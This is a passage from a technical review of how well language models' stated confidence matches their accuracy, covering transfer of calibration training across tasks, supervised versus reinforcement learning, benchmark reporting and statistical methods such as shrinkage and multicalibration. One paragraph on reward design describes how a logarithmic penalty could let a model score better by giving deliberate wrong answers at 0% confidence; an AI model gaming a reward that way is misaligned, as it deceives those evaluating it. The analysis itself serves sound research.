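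*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied how people act on phrases of confidence and doubt. Participants saw hard questions about capital cities and the beginning of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the system or look up the answer later. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. They relied nearly 90% of the time on both confident answers and plain ones, which had neither kind of phrase, so they treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

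In a second experiment, groups of 25 people answered 50 questions each and learned after every decision whether it was right. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer from the system and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. For one group, the system gave five wrong answers in confident words during the first 20 questions. This group still scored lower on the remaining 30 questions, even though the system's phrases were reliable again. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a few misleading uses can make a phrase less useful to readers even after it has become reliable.

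Zhou and colleagues used only questions about capitals, so they didn't test how well a reader would do on a different kind of question. The earlier example with λ = 3 shows how far off the reader could be. Someone who learned how reliable the phrase is on questions where the model is right 90% of the time would expect about 4 errors in every 100 answers that contain it, but would find about 44 on questions where the model is right only 30% of the time.

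## Calibration trained on some tasks and tested on others

Researchers test whether calibration is one general skill by training a model's confidence on some tasks, such as trivia, and measuring it on others, such as arithmetic. On the new tasks, the model usually keeps some of its new ability to rank questions by how likely it is to answer them correctly, but its overall confidence is often too high or too low.

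### Training on trivia alone

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They took questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and had the model answer each one 30 times with some randomness. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data. They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict the labels, so the best prediction for that question was a 67% chance of "I know".

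The largest model was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues also tested it on arithmetic, Python programming, school maths problems (GSM8K) and LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on all the tasks except GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
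|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.151 | 0.87 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.194 | 0.99 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.431 | 0.85 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.69 | 0.164 | 0.88 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model separated right answers from wrong ones better on arithmetic (AUC 0.93) than on trivia (0.86), but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic. Adding arithmetic to the training raised the arithmetic AUC only from 0.93 to 0.99 but cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. Much of the earlier error therefore probably came from predicted probabilities that were too high or too low overall.

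On LAMBADA, the model's Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. The difference, 0.181, is a lower bound on the mean squared calibration error, so the root-mean-square gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was at least 42 points. The model gave low probabilities to nearly all the LAMBADA questions, whether or not it could answer them. It was mostly underconfident on the other new tasks too.

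GSM8K is the only fair test of the broader training, because the other four tasks were part of it. The AUC on GSM8K rose from 0.62 to 0.75 and calibration improved, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. (The Brier scores on GSM8K say little, because the model got most of these problems wrong and low predictions score well.)

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model learns to predict which questions it can answer itself or only which are hard for any model. They trained two models of the same size, A and B, that had learned from different text, and compared their predictions on questions that only one of them could answer. On average, model A predicted a 46% chance of success on questions that only A could answer and 41% on those that only B could. Model B averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. The gaps of 5 and 7 points show that the predictions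 depended partly on each model's own abilities, but apparently the models had mostly learned how hard trivia questions are in general, which would be of limited use in judging a Python problem.

### Consistent answers and right answers

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, and kept whole topics back for testing. On those topics, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04.

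Accuracy on a question here means the probability that the model gives to the right option. Yax and colleagues compared it with the model's consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. If a question has M options and the model gives option j the probability $p_j$, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1+\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j}{\log M}.$$

Consistency is 0 for an even split between the options and 1 for full certainty in one of them. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

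On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was much too high on many questions where the model kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their confidence was again closer to consistency than to accuracy. The less a question resembled the training data, the further confidence moved towards consistency.

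This helps explain why training only partly carries over. A model can estimate how consistently it would answer any question, which is useful on new tasks because consistent answers are usually more accurate. But it seems to need training on very similar questions to identify which of its consistent answers are wrong. Yax and colleagues mostly measured correlation rather than calibration, however, and they tested small models that answered without writing out any reasoning.

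### From trivia and maths to medicine and law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) ran the best test across subjects, reported in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*. They trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on trivia, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a set of college-level exam questions). For each question, they sampled several answers and counted how many matched the most common one. They worked out how often answers with that much agreement were right, and trained each model to state this figure as its confidence.

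Steyvers and colleagues trained some versions of the model to rate single answers, some to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and some to do both. The table gives the ECE and then the AUC of GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence on three sets not used in training. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MetaMedQA covers medical cases and LegalBench covers legal reasoning.

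| Test set | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.18, 0.73 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.13, 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.18, 0.75 | 0.27, 0.69 | 0.15, 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.33, 0.58 | 0.20, 0.63 | 0.27, 0.58 | 0.15, 0.66 |

Training the model to rate its answers improved calibration on the medical and legal questions, so some of the skill carried over to new subjects. But the remaining calibration errors of 0.18 and 0.20 were much larger than the 0.04 to 0.08 on new questions from the datasets used in training. Accuracy hardly changed, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement in calibration.

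On TruthfulQA, the AUC rose but so did the ECE, from 0.10 to 0.18, although the increase in ECE wasn't statistically significant. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. Steyvers and colleagues based the training on agreement between answers, so it may have taught the model too little about such mistakes. The higher ECE could also mean the model became too cautious on this set.

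Learning to rate answers did little to help the model compare questions, and vice versa. Training it to compare questions didn't raise the AUC of its stated confidence on any of the three sets, and significantly lowered the ECE only on LegalBench. Training it to rate answers made it significantly better at picking the question it would get right, but only on MetaMedQA. It is surprising that AUC didn't improve, because both tasks require a model to tell which questions it is surer about. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Training on both tasks gave the lowest ECE on the medical and legal questions, and in Llama it raised the average AUC of stated confidence on the new sets from 0.70 to 0.74.

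### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

Confidence training on one set of maths problems can improve calibration on other reasoning problems. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had two small models answer each GSM8K training problem ten times and trained each model to state the percentage of its answers that were right. They trained only the stated confidence, not the reasoning or the answer. The table gives ECE before and after this training on new GSM8K problems, harder maths problems (MATH-500) and science exam questions (ARC-Challenge).

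| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.11 |

Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 also rose, from 41% to 57%. After the training, it wrote longer solutions and checked its work more often when its confidence was low. If Llama was overconfident throughout, the higher accuracy alone would account for about half of the fall in ECE. Qwen became better calibrated on MATH-500 but no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, since its AUC stayed at 0.60.

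*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports that confidence training carried over to other tasks within each of two families, but not from one family to the other. One family requires reasoning, and the other requires the model to find or copy information. Training across families made both calibration and accuracy worse.

The paper's explanation is that confidence means something different in each family. On a maths problem the uncertainty is about the reasoning, while on a retrieval task it is about whether the model has found the right evidence. When the researchers separated these two kinds of uncertainty, supervised training carried over between the families again.

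A difference in accuracy between the tasks could also cause part of this pattern. If a model learns to state high confidence on easy retrieval tasks and keeps doing so on harder reasoning problems, it will be overconfident on the harder problems, even if confidence means the same thing in both kinds of task. This would explain the worse calibration but not the fall in accuracy.

The answer format could explain both. Training on short, copied answers might make a model less likely to work through a maths problem, leaving it less accurate and with less to base its confidence on. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) reports that making a model reason before it answers helps it judge its confidence, in experiments on both fact retrieval and maths. The benefit of reasoning may therefore not be specific to one family. To rule out both explanations, researchers would have to compare the families at equal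 accuracy and with answers of similar length. Separating the two uncertainties worked, but that doesn't rule out these explanations, because the separation may also help the model recognize the kind of task.

Steyvers and colleagues found no such conflict between maths and trivia. Training on GSM8K, trivia and MMLU-Pro together gave an ECE of 0.06 on GSM8K and 0.08 on trivia. Training on GSM8K or trivia alone gave 0.04 and 0.08 respectively. But their trivia questions came without a text to search, so the model had to answer from memory. Training on both kinds of question is also an easier test than training on one and testing on the other.

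### Where the answer comes from

Two models can be equally accurate even though one remembers the facts and the other reads them in text the user supplies. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, another ICML 2026 paper, tested whether such differences affect calibration. The researchers compared smaller and compressed models, partly erased a model's memory, cut its reasoning short or gave it evidence to read. Models with similar accuracy often had very different calibration. Incomplete or outdated memory caused much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from supplied evidence.

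One possible reason is that a model can be consistent without being accurate. It can give the same wrong answer every time if it has learned a fact only partly or learned an outdated version, whereas a model that has learned nothing relevant is more likely to spread its probability over several answers.

However, a model that doesn't know the answer at all may still fail to express suitable doubt. *BAS* (2026), which evaluates stated confidence by the decisions it would support, found that leading models had an ECE near zero on multiple-choice medical questions. But even these models had trouble expressing uncertainty appropriately on questions that required specific facts they lacked.

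Models' predictions of whether they will answer correctly can change when they are given relevant text. Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and their model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the prediction rose to 78%, although they had trained the model to make these predictions using only questions without articles.

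In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five open models on trivia questions with and without a text. They asked each model whether its own answers were correct and used the token probability of "yes" as its confidence. Supplying a text lowered ECE in all five models. For Qwen3-4B, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.16, but the share of wrong answers fell by a similar proportion, from 46% to 27%. The text may therefore have improved calibration mainly by making the answers more accurate.

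A comparison at similar accuracy fits the ICML paper better. GLM-4 9B correctly answered 65% of the GSM8K maths problems and 61% of the trivia questions without a text to consult. It was better calibrated on the maths problems, which required reasoning (ECE 0.14), than on the trivia, which required recall (ECE 0.32). This is only one model, and the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

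Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers it produces itself, often with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Xie and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning favours calibrated token probabilities, while reinforcement learning favours extreme ones.

A small example shows why. Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to 60% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and that the model answers "yes" with probability q. Supervised training minimizes the average loss

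$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at q = 0.6, the calibrated value. The average reward in reinforcement learning is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest at q = 1. The model earns the most by always answering "yes", so its token probability approaches 100% although the answer is right only 60% of the time.

Xie and colleagues tested this by training three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data. They used supervised fine-tuning for one and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, for another. For the third, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

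| Version | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly worked best. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the results only partly support this. ECE fell with both methods, and AUC fell only with DPO. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which is plausible for GRPO, since its accuracy rose by 2.4 points and its ECE fell by 2.8. But Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so there was no version without it for comparison. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about what damaged the model's calibration than about whether supervised training can repair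 it.

Supervised fine-tuning also made the model's confidence more useful for decisions. Xie and colleagues had the model look up a text whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions for which the original model looked up a text only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were near 0 or 100%. For the fine-tuned model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

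Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so these results don't show whether calibration transfers to other tasks. The training data also included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so supervised fine-tuning taught the model directly how confident to be.

Supervised training doesn't always improve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have learned only to predict the next token, can be well calibrated about the meaning of their answers. But instruction tuning, which often uses the same supervised method, usually made calibration worse on translated exams and on multiple-choice questions about census respondents. The loss function rewards matching the training examples, which may differ from the questions the model later has to answer. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* found miscalibration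 with every learning method it tested when there were few training examples.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that the stated confidence of reasoning models, which developers usually train with reinforcement learning, was consistently better calibrated than that of comparable models without such training. The paper attributes this to their longer reasoning, during which they can adjust their confidence. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Xie and colleagues, who measured token probabilities instead of stated confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' ability to monitor themselves, describes the effect of this later training as still unclear.

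### Rewarding calibration directly

Developers can also include confidence in the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence c with its answer. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score of that answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out to

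$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

For a given answer, the model's average reward is highest when it states c = p, the answer's true chance of being right. That average is then p², so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper score would work here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could encourage deliberate mistakes. Suppose the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model with a 50% chance of being right would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average by making an honest attempt and stating 50% confidence. It could score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With this penalty, an honest attempt scores better on average only if the chance of being right is above about 65%.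 With the Brier score, an honest attempt always scores at least as well on average as a deliberate mistake.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR substantially improved calibration on both the training tasks and new ones, with little effect on accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. RLCR also did better than separate classifiers trained to assign a confidence to finished answers.

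Rewards can't train a model to use confidence levels that it never tries. Wang and colleagues explain that the usual training method has the model produce several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the model states 90% or 95% in all of them, it gets no reward for stating 40%, even when 40% would be right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that after training with RLCR, models still used only a few values, whether their answers were right or wrong. It proposes reading the confidence from the model's output probabilities, so that training can adjust it directly even if the model never writes a better number. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

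Another option is supervised training on a better source of confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal state whether its answer was right, then trained the model to state a confidence based on that estimate. For Qwen3-14B, the ECE on factual questions fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of data used in training and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other data. The improvement extended to unfamiliar questions, but the remaining error there was nearly five times as large. When the model gave several answers to the same question, the classifier was only slightly better than chance at ranking the right ones above the wrong ones. It was better at identifying questions the model was likely to get wrong than at identifying which answers were wrong.

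## How to test calibration across many tasks

Testing calibration across tasks requires a separate result for each task, because a single calibration figure can't show whether a model is overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. Few published evaluations report these separate results.

### What benchmarks and developers report

HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, was an early attempt to measure calibration across many tasks. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a domain and a language. They measured calibration alongside accuracy and five other qualities, and gave every model the same prompts with five worked examples. Higher accuracy went with worse calibration on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but with better calibration on OpenBookQA,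 a set of science questions. The models are long out of date, but Liang and colleagues published all the prompts and answers, so other researchers can still reanalyse the results.

The best-known calibration figures since then come with a test called Humanity's Last Exam, and they aren't broken down. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 hard questions in dozens of subjects. The Scale AI leaderboard for the test gives each model's accuracy and one calibration error, based on stated confidence. The error is a root mean square (RMS),

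$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2},$$

which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does and is never smaller than ECE with the same bins.

On the August 2025 leaderboard, calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. Two models with similar accuracy, 22% and 20%, had calibration errors of 72 and 34 points. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and gives a margin of error for accuracy but not for calibration. Scale Labs, which hosts a newer version, uses the same calibration measure.

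These errors are hard to compare between models with different accuracy. A model that always states 100% confidence has an error of 100% minus its accuracy, so its error falls as it gets more answers right. The next table makes this comparison for three newer models. The results come from a copy of Wikipedia's article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, which is a weaker source than the leaderboard.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
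|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 68 |

The three errors are similar, but claiming certainty in every answer would have raised Gemini's by only 4 points and GPT-5 Pro's by 19.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. According to the same article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers partially replicated the result. If 30% of the answers in a subject were wrong, a model that was certain and right every time would appear overconfident by 30 percentage points. The test's makers also accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, which raises the measured error further.

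ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models by Brier score. The most accurate model didn't have the best score, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence. A ranking by Brier score isn't purely a ranking by calibration, though.

Developers' own reports rarely help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in those they reviewed. They consulted at least some of those reports in May 2026, so their review doesn't cover models released since then. They propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result, adding a column for it to leaderboards, and having reviewers treat a missing score like missing training details. They also support a proposal to score tests so that a confident mistake is penalized more than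 "I don't know".

An extra column would be a clear improvement, but on a test with dozens of subjects it would still contain a pooled figure.

### Choosing tasks and recording the setup

No widely used standard specifies how many tasks and questions a calibration test needs. The sample sizes and margins below come from applying ordinary statistical formulas to invented examples.

A tester who wants to know how a model does on tasks in general needs a sample of tasks as well as a sample of questions. Suppose the true signed gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, and the difference between confidence and outcome on a single question has a standard deviation of σ. With T randomly chosen tasks and n questions per task, the standard error of the average gap is

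$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Tn}}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 6 points between tasks (τ) and 40 points between questions within a task (σ). Testing 600 questions on each of 10 tasks then gives a standard error of 2.0 points, while spreading the same 6,000 questions over 60 tasks gives 0.9 points. Adding questions per task reduces only the error from sampling questions, so it can't make up for having too few tasks.

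The tasks should be chosen at random from a list of what people will use the model for, because convenient tasks tend to resemble one another. Sixty multiple-choice exams, for example, would show how calibration varies between exam subjects but not between exams and census records. HELM's division by task, domain and language is a reasonable start for the list, and the comparisons in earlier sections suggest also dividing it by, for example, the fact to predict and the difficulty of the questions.

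The tester also has to measure calibration the same way in every task. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), a later version of *Asking Is Not Enough*, includes a checklist based on its findings about prompts. The checklist is meant for comparing stated confidence with token probability, but most of it applies to any calibration test.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompt for the answer | Its full text and the settings used to generate the answer |
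| Answer scored | Whether the token probability and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer |
| Prompt for the token probability | Its full text, including the chat format, and where the answer begins |
| Combining tokens | The method, such as a geometric mean or the first token alone |
| Correctness | The rule for counting an answer as right, and the answer format |
| Measures | AUC as well as ECE, with the bins or other method used for ECE |
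| Uncertainty | Margins of error for the difference between two confidence signals on the same answers |
| Supplied answers | Their source and exact wording, if the model rates answers it is given |

They ask for both AUC and ECE because accuracy affects which signal has the lower ECE. In 8 of the 10 cases where a model got more than half the questions right, the high token probabilities measured after the full confidence prompt had a lower ECE than the low ones measured after the question alone. This never happened when a model got fewer than half right. AUC was higher with the full confidence prompt in all 20 cases.

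It would also help to report the share of answers that the tester had to discard and the source of the confidence. Kim and Kang left out answers in which their program couldn't find both a guess and a probability. In one case these made up 10% of the total, often because a long answer reached the length limit before giving both. If the discarded answers are worse than the rest, leaving them out makes the model look too accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also want every evaluation to state the source of the confidence. For users of a chatbot, it should be the confidence the model states.

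If a system will check answers from another model or from people, Kim and Kang advise calibrating it on answers from that source.

### Measuring each task

Each task needs at least a signed gap, an ECE and an AUC. The signed gap needs the fewest labels, meaning answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Its 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{BS}-G^2}{n}},$$

where BS is the task's Brier score and G its signed gap. This works because BS is the mean square of the differences between confidence and outcome, and G is their mean. If a model states the same confidence every time, BS − G² equals a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy. The table gives the number of labelled answers needed in that case.

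| Accuracy | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 65% | 88 | 350 | 972 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 |

At 80% accuracy, 62 labeled questions are enough to estimate the signed gap between average confidence and accuracy to within 10 points, and 246 are enough to estimate it to within 5. MMLU subjects average 246 questions, enough for the 5-point margin. The test needs more questions if several of them depend on the same text or event.

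AUC is less precise because it depends on comparing right answers with wrong ones, and an accurate model gives few wrong ones. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the margin of error for an AUC of 0.75 is about 0.11, by a standard approximation. With 246 answers at the same accuracy, the margin is still about 0.07.

ECE is too high by chance in small samples, so it needs a correction before anyone compares tasks of different sizes. The correction is simplest for squared errors. Suppose bin m has $k_m$ answers. Its squared gap between accuracy and confidence is too high by an amount that can be estimated from the accuracy, so the corrected error is

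$$\hat{E}^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{k_m}{n}\left[\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}_m(1-\mathrm{acc}_m)}{k_m-1}\right].$$

If a bin holds ten answers with 80% confidence and seven are right, the squared gap is 0.01 and the estimated noise is 0.7 × 0.3 / 9, or 0.023. The bin therefore contributes a negative amount, and a gap of this size is no evidence of miscalibration. For a perfectly calibrated model, positive and negative contributions average out to about zero, regardless of task size. The tester should average $\hat{E}^2$ over tasks before taking the square root, because taking the root for each task would require setting negative values to zero, which would bring back the upward bias.

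### Real differences and chance

Suppose a tester measures a model's signed gap on 57 tasks with 100 questions each, and accuracy is about 80%. The average gap is +5 points, and the standard deviation across tasks is 7 points. Part of this spread is chance, because each gap has a standard error of 40/√100, or 4 points.

Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so the real standard deviation is

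$$\tau=\sqrt{7^2-4^2}=\sqrt{33}\approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

Chance therefore accounts for about a third of the variance (16 of 49), and real differences between tasks account for the rest. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the 95% range for the real standard deviation, estimated at 5.7 points, is about 4 to 8 points. With only 10 tasks, the range would be about 3 to 12, which is another reason to test many tasks.

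On 57 tasks, some will look miscalibrated even if the model is perfectly calibrated on all of them. If each measured gap has a standard error of 4 points, the highest of the 57 would average about +9 points and the lowest about −9. If the tester checked each task separately at the 95% level, about three would appear miscalibrated on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%. To keep that chance at 5% across all the tasks, the tester would have to count only gaps above 13 points as evidence of miscalibration. If the labels are affordable, it is better to retest the worst task with new questions.

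**Shrinkage.** The measured gap of an extreme task usually owes something to luck, so a better estimate lies closer to the average. If a task's measured gap is g, the average over tasks is $\bar{g}$ and the standard error for the task is s, the estimate is

$$\hat{g}=\bar{g}+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(g-\bar{g}).$$

In the example, the fraction is 33/49, or 0.67. The highest of the 57 measured gaps might well be +21 points. Shrinkage reduces it to 5 + 0.67 × 16, or about +16, which is roughly the gap we would expect if we tested that task again. The fraction would be 0.34 with 25 questions per task and 0.95 with 1,000, so the more questions a task has, the less shrinkage changes its measured gap.

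Shrinkage assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate calibration on another. A single hospital prediction task among 56 exam subjects could have a real calibration gap of 30 points, and pulling its estimate towards the exam average would make that estimate worse.

**A new task.** The average gap of +5 points has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, which gives a range of +3 to +7. This range is for the average over many tasks, and a new task can fall far outside it. The range for the new task's own gap, called a prediction interval, is about

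$$\bar{g}\pm 2\sqrt{\tau^2+\frac{7^2}{57}}.$$

In the example, the interval for a new task is −7 to +17 points. Adding questions to the same 57 tasks would hardly narrow it, because most of the width comes from real differences between tasks. The interval is valid only if the new task comes from the same population as the others and the gaps are roughly normally distributed. If the 57 tasks are all exam subjects, it applies only to another exam subject.

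### Multicalibration

Tasks are hard to test separately when they overlap. A single question can be about mathematics, require only school knowledge and be ambiguously worded. Multicalibration requires a model's confidence to be calibrated within each group on a list, even when the groups overlap. In an example from *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), if medicine is one of the groups, users can trust the scores on average across medical questions.

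For a group g, Detommaso and colleagues measure the average squared calibration error

$$E_g=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(P(Y{=}1\mid C,\,g)-C\bigr)^2\Bigm|\,g\Bigr],$$

where P(Y = 1 | C, g) is the share of right answers in the group at confidence C. They call a model approximately multicalibrated if, for every group on the list,

$$E_g<\frac{\alpha}{P(g)},$$

where P(g) is the group's share of all questions and α sets how strict the requirement is. Small groups get much more leeway. With α = 0.001, a group that makes up half the questions can have a typical error of up to 4 points, but a group with 1% of them can have one of 32.

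The basic method for this corrects one error at a time. It rounds the confidences to a grid, such as multiples of 10%, and checks every combination of a group and a confidence level. If answers about mathematics with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the method lowers their confidence to 60%. It always starts with the combination that contributes most to the error, which depends on both the number of answers and the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Correcting one group can make the confidences less accurate for another that shares some of its questions, so the method checks again after each step. It eventually stops because every correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero, by at least a minimum amount.

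With many groups, some combinations contain only a few answers, and the program starts correcting apparent errors that are due to chance. Detommaso and colleagues reduced this problem by correcting larger sets, such as all mathematics answers with a confidence of 80% or less. They also stopped the program when the Brier score on separate questions no longer improved, or when the next set to correct was too small.

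They tested the methods with four models from 2023 or earlier. They had a language model group the MMLU questions by topic, then measured the error on MMLU's own topics. The table compares two versions of multicalibration with the two-number correction described for the census data, which ignores the groups and changes the level and spread of all the confidences in the same way. Each figure is an average squared error, so 0.09 corresponds to a typical gap of 30 points.

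| Topic | Before | Ordinary correction | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.178 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| History | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Average of all 16 topics | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

The improved version had the lowest average error, 0.023. The ordinary correction reached 0.027, which is about 94% of the same improvement, without using the groups. The basic version did worse than the ordinary correction. Most of the error in these models was apparently common to all topics, much as it was on the XNLI genres that Li, Khandelwal and Guu studied. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, since Detommaso and colleagues tested on only a fifth of the questions and some topics are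 small.

Research outside language models also supports this. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, training a model with ordinary calibration sometimes gave better multicalibration than setting some of the data aside for a separate multicalibration step. Losing that training data may hurt more than the extra step helps. A tester should therefore try an ordinary correction first, and correct by group only if the remaining errors differ between groups.

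### Finding groups that nobody has listed

Multicalibration needs a list of groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar search for miscalibrated regions without one, using only the questions, the model's confidences and whether the answers were right.

Their method estimates the error on a question from the errors on similar questions. If K(x, x_i) is a weight that is large when questions x and x_i are similar and close to zero when they aren't, the estimate for question x is

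$$\hat{\delta}(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,(y_i-c_i)}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}.$$

A negative value means that the model is overconfident around x, and a positive value that it is underconfident.

The result depends on which questions count as similar. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small network to determine this from the language model's internal representation of each question. They train it to make the average of $\hat{\delta}(x)^2$ as large as possible. This favors separating questions on which the language model is overconfident from those on which it is underconfident, because their errors cancel when they are close together, which lowers the average.

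The network could make the errors look very large by treating every question as unlike all the others, because each estimate would then reflect only one right or wrong answer. The training therefore penalizes questions with too few similar neighbours. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose the method's settings by adding the estimated errors to the confidences on a separate set of questions and checking whether the Brier score improves.

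The first test of the method used artificial data with three clusters of points. The simulated model was overconfident in one cluster, underconfident in another and calibrated in the third, so its calibration looked nearly perfect when the clusters were pooled. Although the method was not given the clusters, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

They then applied it to 48 combinations of 12 language models and four question sets. In 18 of these, the calibration error in the overconfident or underconfident region, whichever was worse, was at least 0.06 higher than the error over all questions. Such regions contained 41% of the test questions on average. When Qwen3-8B predicted which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, its error over all questions was moderate, but the search found large errors in opposite directions. The dataset's own division into "helpful"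 and "harmless" questions didn't fully capture these errors.

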